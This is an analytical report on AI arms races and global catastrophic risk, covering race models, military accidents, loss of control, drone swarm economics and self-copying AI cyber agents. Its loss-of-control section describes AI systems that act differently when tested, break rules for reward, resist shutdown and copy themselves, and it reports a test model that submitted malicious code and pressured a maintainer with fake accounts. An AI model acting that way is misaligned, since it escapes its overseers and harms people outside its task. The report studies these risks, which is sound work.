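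That finding can be read in two ways. A build-up may be most dangerous between states that already distrust each other, because each assumes the worst about the other's new weapons. Or the rivalry may cause both the build-up and the war. States that expect to fight arm first, so arming would precede war even if it didn't cause it. In that case, a treaty that limited weapons without settling the dispute would prevent few wars. Comparing rivals only with other rivals partly controls for the effect of rivalry, but rivalries vary in intensity over time, and governments arm fastest when they privately think war is close. Researchers also can't settle the question with an experiment, because they can't assign arms races to states at random.

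The Cold War is the most relevant case for military AI, but it does not clearly support either side. Caughley observes that nuclear arms races have not inevitably led to nuclear war, though the one between the superpowers brought highly dangerous moments and many proxy wars. He also cites research on India and Pakistan which suggests that a nuclear build-up is most dangerous early on, before the rivals have learned to manage crises. The United States and China are long-standing rivals, the group in which arms races most often precede war, but they also have nuclear weapons, which seem to weaken the link. The statistics cannot show which of these factors matters more, because almost none of the wars they cover were between nuclear powers.

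## How racing could weaken safety and lead to loss of control

Rivalry could cause a catastrophe without a war by pushing states or companies to release systems they do not understand. Suppose two laboratories are close to building an AI that would bring its owner great wealth and military power. Each could spend another year testing it, but if only one does, it will probably finish second and its rival will get most of the benefit. A disaster caused by the rival's untested system would harm everyone, including the laboratory that ran the tests. Both laboratories may therefore skip the tests, even though they would prefer that both ran them.

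Companies pollute rivers for similar reasons, but a polluter can live upstream, while a laboratory that caused a worldwide disaster would suffer along with everyone else. The temptation to take that risk therefore depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. A competitor that could easily accept a rival's victory has little reason to risk its own survival to win.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a mathematical model. Teams numbering n compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so each unit of safety offsets a unit of capability. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.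 Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, while differences in skill can be worth up to ten points. When µ is close to zero, skill barely counts and the most reckless team nearly always wins.

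Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each race it wins instead of losing gains it se. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

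εse/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

For two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. A team that cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The added risk lowers its payoff by the same amount, 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so it has no reason to make the cut. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose total safety, each could expect 0.5 and there would be no disaster. But either team could then raise its expected payoff to 0.54 by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.9, because it would win about 60% of the time. Its rival's payoff would drop to about 0.4, giving the rival a reason to cut its own safety too.

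The model also covers cases in which teams know their own capability, or everyone's. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
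| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks with safety than a team with an even chance. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take such risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Less hostility between teams and a greater role for skill reduce the danger in every case.

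Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, but it has to take enough risk to stay ahead. If its lead over the second team is Δ, the highest safety level it can maintain is Δ/e, because at any higher level the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Two teams that know they are evenly matched therefore take almost no precautions.

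This can be reconciled with Belfield and Ruhl, who recommend better intelligence as a remedy for imaginary races, because every team in the model really is racing. News that a supposed rival has dropped out, as Germany had by 1942, reduces the number of competitors and so makes everyone safer, while news that a real rival is close behind increases the danger.

Much of the result depends on enmity (e). At e = 1, a government would consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster that might kill its own citizens. Few governments could defend that view if the disaster were human extinction. When µ = 1 and two teams know nothing of each other's capability, the danger disappears once e falls to 0.5. Real competitors with moderate enmity might still gamble if they underestimated the risk, but the model does not allow for this because its teams know exactly how dangerous each level of safety is.

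The model also assumes that only first place counts and that safety work always slows a team down, but some safety work makes a system more useful, because a product that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. The teams choose once, simultaneously, without promises, inspections or a regulator. Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams which trusted each other could agree to leave the equilibrium. The model shows how sensible competitors could reach an outcome none of them wants, but its percentages are not forecasts.

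### Technology roulette

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made a military version of the argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Danzig accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its adversaries, but argues that superiority is not the same as security, because superior weapons deter attacks but not accidents. Armed forces that introduce novel, complex, opaque and interacting systems should expect accidents, sabotage and unintended effects. Danzig concludes that the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

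Armstrong's teams choose to run a known risk, whereas Danzig thinks nobody can estimate the risk reliably. A military could follow all its own rules and still deploy something whose behavior it cannot predict. Competition makes this worse because a weapon that one country develops soon reaches others, whose safety standards may be lower and less well funded.

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* is named after a game in which the danger comes from repeated play. If each of fifty new systems had an independent 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. These figures are only illustrative, since Danzig's complaint is that the true ones are unknown.

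Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with Danzig, gives several examples. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, and the fallout contaminated more than 600 people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as an enemy, and two airmen died because the operators did not overrule it in time. The army then ordered the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and its battery killed a US Navy pilot.

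To prevent such mistakes, many officials rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each use of force. Danzig thinks this safeguard is weak and getting weaker. The crew of a missile battery sees the aircraft only on a screen, and the computer that recommends an attack also supplies the information on that screen. Armies also cannot test their systems against what an enemy will do, the way a company can test a self-driving car on public roads, because enemies try to be surprising.

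Danzig's largest example is the outbreak of the First World War. In August 1914 the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia but not France. His generals replied that the mobilisation plan was too intricate to change, and that trying to would cause chaos in the army. The head of the army's railway section later insisted that the trains could have been turned around. If he was right, the technology was more flexible than its operators believed, which would still support Danzig's point about systems that people do not fully understand.

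The Patriot accidents killed three people, and a failure on that scale would have to escalate to cause a global catastrophe. *Machine Failing* (2024) suggests one way this could happen. Navies still use navigation software like that on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, and an accident at sea could be among the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. The false alarms from computerised warning systems during the Cold War are an even more worrying precedent.

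### Whether rivalry makes armed forces careless

Danzig shows that armed forces have accidents with new technology, but the racing argument also depends on rivalry making those accidents more likely. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. His example of the harm shortcuts can do is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow pattern. In April 2000 that pattern caused a crash that killed 19 people. Four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 in all.

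However, the programme manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign competitor. The Osprey case is good evidence that armed forces skip tests under pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure comes from rivals, because budget and career concerns can create it on their own.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to want reliable equipment, since commanders want to control their forces and an unpredictable weapon may kill the soldiers who use it. Scharre notes that military versions of a product are often sturdier than commercial ones, even if this makes them bulkier or harder to use. He attributes the American submarine fleet's extremely low accident rate to strict procedures. The Soviet and later Russian fleet had many more accidents, though both fleets faced the same rivalry. This difference suggests that an organisation can stay careful during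 a long and dangerous competition, but that its care does not make its competitor careful.

Yet armed forces tolerate accidents that few civilian employers would accept. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Slow procurement also offers little protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight.

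AI makes the problem harder because nobody has a settled way to test it. RAND reported in 2019 that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, ordered a new framework for testing and monitoring military AI.

American policy has since changed direction. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. In it, the secretary tells the armed forces that, because they are in a race, moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they slow things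 down. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez) reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department was "blowing up" barriers in testing and evaluation and would now treat them as operational risks.

This is a clear example of the reasoning that Armstrong and Scharre warn about. An official has chosen to accept less reliable systems rather than delay, because of a race. However, Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment", and the strategy covers office software as well as tools that help to plan and carry out attacks, so some of the delays it targets may not protect anyone. The order to hurry is evidence of intent, but it does not show how many poorly tested systems have reached the field or how dangerous they are.

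### Losing control of a superintelligence

The systems in Hegseth's strategy could fail badly, but people might lose control of them only briefly. The winner of a race to superintelligence, however, might be unable to switch off the AI it had built. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a race would expose the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the competition might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the AI altogether.

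The country that starts a race may not win it. Rendall and colleagues' warning that the United States could be overtaken depends on their view that China is not yet racing and that American behaviour could provoke it to start. If China were going to race anyway, slowing down would make the United States more likely to be overtaken.

War could come about in several ways. Rivals in a hurry might hand more decisions to machines, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons. They would also find it hard to judge the balance of power, since nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Either might also fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall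 and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

The danger of losing control begins with the way developers train AI. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system may therefore behave well in every test and then pursue something else after its release. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist being shut down, because it could achieve almost nothing once it was off. It might spread copies of itself across the internet or persuade people to keep it running. Even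 without hating anyone, it might use resources that people need to live.

Racing makes loss of control more likely because building a powerful AI is easier than building a safe one. A race would leave less time to work on alignment, draw money and researchers away from it, and encourage secrecy between the countries that most need to compare results. It would also give the least careful competitor a good chance of finishing first. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at AGI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In Armstrong's terms, those officials would have an enmity close to 1.

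The weakest point in this argument is the uncertainty about how likely a superintelligence is to have dangerous goals. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues quote a review from the same year which found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Racing increases whatever risk there is. Even a reckless winner may avoid disaster if alignment turns out to be easy, but losing time for safety work could be fatal if alignment is as hard as many researchers fear.

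### Why an AI might arm itself

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI able to improve itself would probably seek military power, even if its makers had built it for peaceful purposes. They build on an older idea in AI safety that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and a better chance of survival. They add that an AI with a goal that covers the whole Earth will sooner or later come into conflict with others who want something else, and must be able to defeat them to reach its goal. They define militarisation broadly, as creating means to kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, so hacking and blackmail count as well as missiles.

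The AI's opponents would include its creators, who might turn it off, as well as governments with weapons and other AI projects. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a thousand teams that each succeed at a random moment in the same year, which would put about eight hours between the first success and the second. A team that learned a rival's AI had begun to improve itself might start its own too early. The result could be two or more AI systems of similar strength, each with a reason to arm against the others. Even a benevolent AI might conclude that it had to take over the world to protect people from a worse one.

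National rivalry could make it easier for an AI to escape human control. An AI that cooperates with a government early in its development gains money, protection and access to weapons, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect military projects to outpace civilian ones at first. They also expect a military AI to end up with distorted values, because some part of humanity would always be its target.

The argument applies to any system whose goals have no limit in space or time, but Turchin and Denkenberger do not show that trained systems will have such goals. An AI with a modest task would have little use for an army. The claim also depends on the size of the AI's lead, because an AI vastly stronger than everyone else could achieve its goals with little violence, while one only slightly ahead might have to fight. They concede that most writers on the subject assume an enormous lead. Still, their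 argument gives a reason to consider war and loss of control together, because an AI that had escaped human control could start a war itself.

### The case for staying ahead

Some people who want the United States to race think a large lead would reduce these dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that with a healthy lead, the country could use some of the extra months to work on alignment when AI systems became dangerous. He argued that Washington could then use its strong position to press other states to accept international safety rules. On this view, a close race is the most dangerous kind, so the United States should try to get far ahead.

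The Oxford model partly supports Aschenbrenner. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises with its lead, and a leader far enough in front takes full precautions. But the leader in the model slows down out of self-interest because it has no better use for its lead, whereas a real government could use its lead to gain more power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration, which seeks "global AI dominance", would use it for safety. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China accepting American superiority without attacking first, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. Espionage might also erase the lead before anyone could use it.

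A simpler argument for racing is that a rival will race anyway, so if the more careful side stops, the less careful side will build the first superintelligence and the world will be no safer. The two-team example shows that this argument can be strong. If one team moves to total safety while its rival stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. The careful team's expected payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125.

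That calculation assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival could see that the other team had committed to total safety, it would not need to take as much risk to win. Under the model's payoffs, its best choice would be a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster would then be about 12%, and the careful team could expect a payoff of 0.33, which is more than it gets from racing. This works only if the rival can see the commitment and believe it, and a government's promise to be careful with software is hard to check. Even so, the claim that a rival will race whatever we do needs evidence. It is also not an argument against slowing down together, which leaves both teams in the example better off than racing does.

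A country can also make its rival safer without slowing down. No government wants its enemy to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect states to share alignment methods if they find them. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

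### Racing and pacing in 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had long defended building powerful AI carefully on the grounds that abstaining would leave it to authoritarian powers. He now wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

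Others wanted to go faster. A few days later, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, told a conference to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Donald Trump answered the September appeal with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China.

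The laboratories' position is what one would expect from the race model. Each would accept a slower pace if the others did, but none had been willing to slow down first by enough to matter. A shared statement does not commit them to slowing down, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Amodei seems to have seen this difficulty, and proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

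An American law would not bind China, where the appeal met with suspicion. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the appeal as an attempt to preserve the companies' market dominance and pointed out that they were still buying computing power and preparing new models. The newspaper has its own reasons to distrust American motives, but the companies did stand to gain from a pause that kept everyone in their current positions, and competitors who are behind will tend to interpret a call for caution as a request to stay behind.

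## Whether drone swarms or AI cyber weapons could cause a global catastrophe

Drone swarms and AI cyber weapons might kill on a global scale without a nuclear warhead, as might a superintelligence that escapes human control. Such a superintelligence is still hypothetical, but these weapons need much less advanced AI. A swarm would consist of small autonomous drones that attack people, and the cyber weapon would be an AI agent that breaks into computer networks and copies itself from one to the next. Either weapon might let a few people do damage that would otherwise take an army.

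### The price of a swarm

The usual starting point is an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Aguirre supposes that factories could soon make small armed drones for $100 each, that half of them would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost. The cost of each death is then:

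price × delivery factor ÷ success rate = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

An attack that killed 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues repeat this figure in the CSER chapter but change Aguirre's "kills" to "casualties", which normally includes the wounded. At the same rate, reaching the chapter's threshold of one million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, and killing ten million people would take 20 million drones and $4 billion. A great power could afford either attack. The Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare group, about $54.6 billion, is more than thirteen times the cost of the larger one.

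Aguirre classes such swarms as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many others with hardly any supporting organisation. With guns or tanks, by contrast, deaths grow roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. He also thinks governments would be more willing to use swarms than nuclear weapons. A swarm could target people by uniform, ethnic group or identity, which might ease the consciences of those who ordered the attack, and it would leave the territory fit to occupy.

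Two of the numbers look too favourable to the attacker. Ukraine's most common weapon is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives a price four times Aguirre's, and that drone still needs a pilot.

The success rate matters more. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, estimates in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. If half of them killed someone, Russia would lose more than four million soldiers in a year. Ukraine claimed to have killed or wounded about 400,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. If 2026 were similar and FPV drones caused every casualty, which they do not, about one drone in twenty would have hit a person. The rate could be higher in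 an attack on a city, because civilians are easier targets than soldiers who are dug in and can jam radio signals, and because many of Ukraine's drones are aimed at vehicles or still in storage. Even so, the war does not support a rate of 50%. The table shows how much the answer changes with a price of $400 and a success rate of 5%.

| Deaths | Drones needed at 50% success | Cost at $100 a drone | Drones needed at 5% success | Cost at $400 a drone |
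|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | 2 million | $1.6 billion |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | 20 million | $16 billion |
| 10 million | 20 million | $4 billion | 200 million | $160 billion |

Both sets of costs include Aguirre's doubling for delivery, which is a guess.

### Cheaper ways to kill

Maas and colleagues doubt that a state would choose a swarm if it already had other weapons of mass destruction. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads. A B61 that killed 100,000 people would cost $49 a death, about an eighth of Aguirre's figure. They also cite a 1969 United Nations study that ranked biological weapons as far cheaper than nuclear ones, though they consider its numbers out of date. They conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons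 of mass destruction, but not dramatically.

This comparison covers only the purchase price. Aguirre replies that nuclear weapons cost billions to develop, while a swarm would cost far less. Maas and colleagues accept part of this, because a swarm needs no fissile material or toxins, whose supply governments control. The cost argument is therefore strong for the United States, Russia and China, which already have nuclear arsenals, but weak for a government without one.

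### Supply after four years of war

In 2023, the strongest practical objection seemed to be that nobody could obtain enough drones. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that armed forces worldwide would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They added that a state preparing to fight an equally powerful one might expand production rapidly, and that a global catastrophe could become possible if all the factories making consumer drones switched to weapons.

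Production has since grown greatly. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, puts output at that level and wants to double it. At that rate, Ukraine makes two million drones in about ten weeks. Growth was still fast in the autumn, when the defence ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures quoted by РБК-Україна. The Russian defence ministry also reports growth, but gives no totals, in Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026).

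The Janes forecast probably concerned larger aircraft, so long-range attack drones make a fairer comparison. Ukraine builds about 300 of these a day and plans to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). At 300 a day, Ukraine builds more in a week than Janes forecast for the whole world in a decade. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to try to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026). Leaked plans describe a factory that could add 28,000 airframes a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones, a long-range Iranian design, by 78% by 2029 (Vivdych, *Russia's secret drone math*, 2026). These figures imply that Russia now makes about 36,000 Shahed-type drones a year, so either the order includes other types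 or one of the estimates is wrong.

China could outproduce both countries. In December 2026, a subsidiary of the state aircraft maker AVIC displayed two jet-powered attack drones designed to be built with car-industry methods. The subsidiary plans to build 10,000 a year, on lines that could make up to 100,000. Newdick (2026) warns in *China’s Shahed-Like Drones Point To A Potentially Alarming New Scale* that these are the manufacturer's figures and that China is not known to have ordered anything like that many.

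Most of the other numbers come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate their own strength or their enemy's. But even if Zelensky's total were five times too high, Ukraine would still make two million drones a year. The supply argument fails for an attack that kills a million people at Aguirre's success rate, but it is stronger for larger attacks. At 5% success, killing ten million people would take 200 million drones, or ten years of production at the level Ukraine hopes to reach.

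Pilots are also in limited supply. Most FPV drones need one, so Ukraine's millions of drones still depend on a large number of pilots and are not weapons of mass destruction by Aguirre's definition. Better autonomy would remove this limit, and armed forces are working on it. Powers mentions a British agreement with Ukraine to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

### Delivery, defence and motive

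An attacker with two million drones would still have to bring them within range of their victims. Maas and colleagues say that their estimates do not address delivery, which would have to reach several regions of the world to cause a global catastrophe. The drones that Ukraine and Russia make by the million are used along a single front, a short flight from their pilots. Drones that can cross a country are far more expensive, and each side makes perhaps a hundred thousand a year. An attacker could carry the small ones on ships or larger aircraft, but would need a vast transport operation that other governments did not notice. Maas and colleagues think terrorists could not manage such an operation.

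The evidence on defence is mixed. Zelensky says Ukraine shoots down more than 90% of ordinary Shaheds but only about 55% of the faster jet-powered ones (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). At 90% interception, an attacker needs ten times as many drones as it would against no defence to have the same effect; at 55%, it needs a little over twice as many. Jet-powered models made up about two-thirds of the drones in some attacks on Kyiv by September, and Newdick puts them at the vast majority of Russia's long-range drones by December. Ukraine is testing new interceptors against them, so the advantage may shift again. Ukraine has also had years of practice, whereas a city at peace would have almost no defence on the first day of an attack.

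The largest obstacle may be a lack of motive, because a state that killed a million people in a nuclear-armed country could expect nuclear retaliation, whatever weapon it used. Maas and colleagues quote the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but probably not most modern nuclear weapons. They conclude that armed forces might add swarms to their arsenals but would not replace their existing deterrents with them. They doubt that swarms will cause a global catastrophe soon, but this also assumes that political, economic and technological conditions do not change.

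They leave open two less studied cases, the use of swarms to deliver other weapons of mass destruction and their use by a government against its own population. In the second case, the government would not need to transport the swarms across oceans and would face little risk of nuclear retaliation. This case would probably fall outside their definition, since the deaths would occur in one country. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns. A government with autonomous weapons might be able to kill on that scale without the large number of participants the genocide required.

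### What it would take to threaten humanity

Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* begins with a deliberately simple calculation of what it would cost to kill everyone with drone swarms. A small camera drone cost $30 in 2018, so one for each of ten billion people would cost $300 billion, before accounting for delivery or defence. Turchin assumes that no superpower would spend more than about $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10.

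Turchin then turns the common objections into conditions that would all have to hold:

- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after machines can find human targets on their own, since it would otherwise be the greater danger.
- Drones or their carriers can travel more than 1,000 kilometres.
- Defences lag behind attacks.
- Great powers build swarms as strategic weapons against civilians, in an arms race or a world war.

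The first two conditions are further from being met than they were in 2018. A basic attack drone costs hundreds of dollars, and general AI has improved much faster than drones have become cheaper. Turchin also expected protection to cost far more than attack, but a Ukrainian foundation buys interceptors for less than $2,000 each, according to Powers, while a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands. Against a $400 drone, the attacker would again have the cost advantage. The fifth condition is political, and the war in Ukraine shows how quickly governments mass-produce drones once they are at war.

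Turchin puts the chance of extinction through swarms at about 1%, without a calculation to support it. He thinks it much more likely that they would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease would reach remote places, and drones would hunt people in the areas between. Humanity could survive the loss of 90% of its population, but survivors of one weapon might die from another. An AI that had escaped human control could also take over an existing robot army, and it would need much less intelligence to kill people this way than if it had to build the army itself. In both cases swarms would add to the risk, but most of the danger would come from the war or the AI.

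### Weapons that copy themselves

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that a rogue physical weapon, such as a drone, is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe because it eventually runs out of fuel, and that software has no such limit. They are concerned with AI agents that armed forces would build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction.

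States would aim AI cyber agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening to cut these off can force an enemy to give way. Small states might also want an agent as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government. If states raced to deploy such agents, one could escape from a laboratory or spread further than its makers intended. It might copy itself to computers in many countries and divide its work among them, so that if defenders shut down some of the machines, the rest could replace them. Defenders would have to find every copy and could never be sure they had. Dubber and Lazar think complete removal might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

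The Conficker worm shows how hard it can be to remove malicious software once it has spread. It infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and hundreds of thousands still carried it a decade later, despite an international effort to remove it. But it did little damage, because that effort cut it off from the people who controlled it. An AI agent that made its own plans would not need instructions from people.

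Dubber and Lazar respond to the technical objection that AI agents are too fragile to work alone against an enemy who tries to deceive them. They argue that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield because data travels in standard formats, and that even simple worms can spread around the world. WannaCry and NotPetya, which could not adapt, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. To the objection that large AI models would be conspicuous when they copied themselves, Dubber and Lazar reply that several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes went unnoticed for too long. They concede that a model spread across distant machines would run slowly and might lose some of its stealth, but expect engineers to solve these problems within a few years.

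Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe more broadly than the CSER chapter does. They take their definition from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed about 230,000 people, less than a quarter of the deaths that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe. An attack could therefore meet Dubber and Lazar's definition and still fall well short of the CSER chapter's.

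### What AI can already do inside a network

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, AI tools could help with every stage of a cyberattack, but no known system could reliably run a whole operation. AI systems have quickly come closer to doing so. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The model sometimes invented passwords or overstated what it had found, which fits the objection that such systems are fragile.

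The UK AI Security Institute published stronger evidence on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had built a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

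This result removes most of the doubt about whether an AI agent can carry out a long attack alone. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It also did not cover whether a model could copy itself to other machines and keep running there, which is central to the argument about containment. The largest models need expensive specialised chips, and most of the computers an agent could break into have none.

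Another of the institute's tests is relevant to accidental escape. In July 2026, with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model did not spread, and the institute found that no harm resulted, but the attack reached people outside the test.

### How many people a cyberattack could kill

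Past cyberattacks on infrastructure have killed very few people. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand, and there were no known deaths. In 2017, WannaCry, a form of ransomware (software that locks computers until the owner pays), disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, but a later study found no rise in deaths. Cyberattacks probably do the most direct harm in hospitals. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled American hospital patients from 2016 to 2021.

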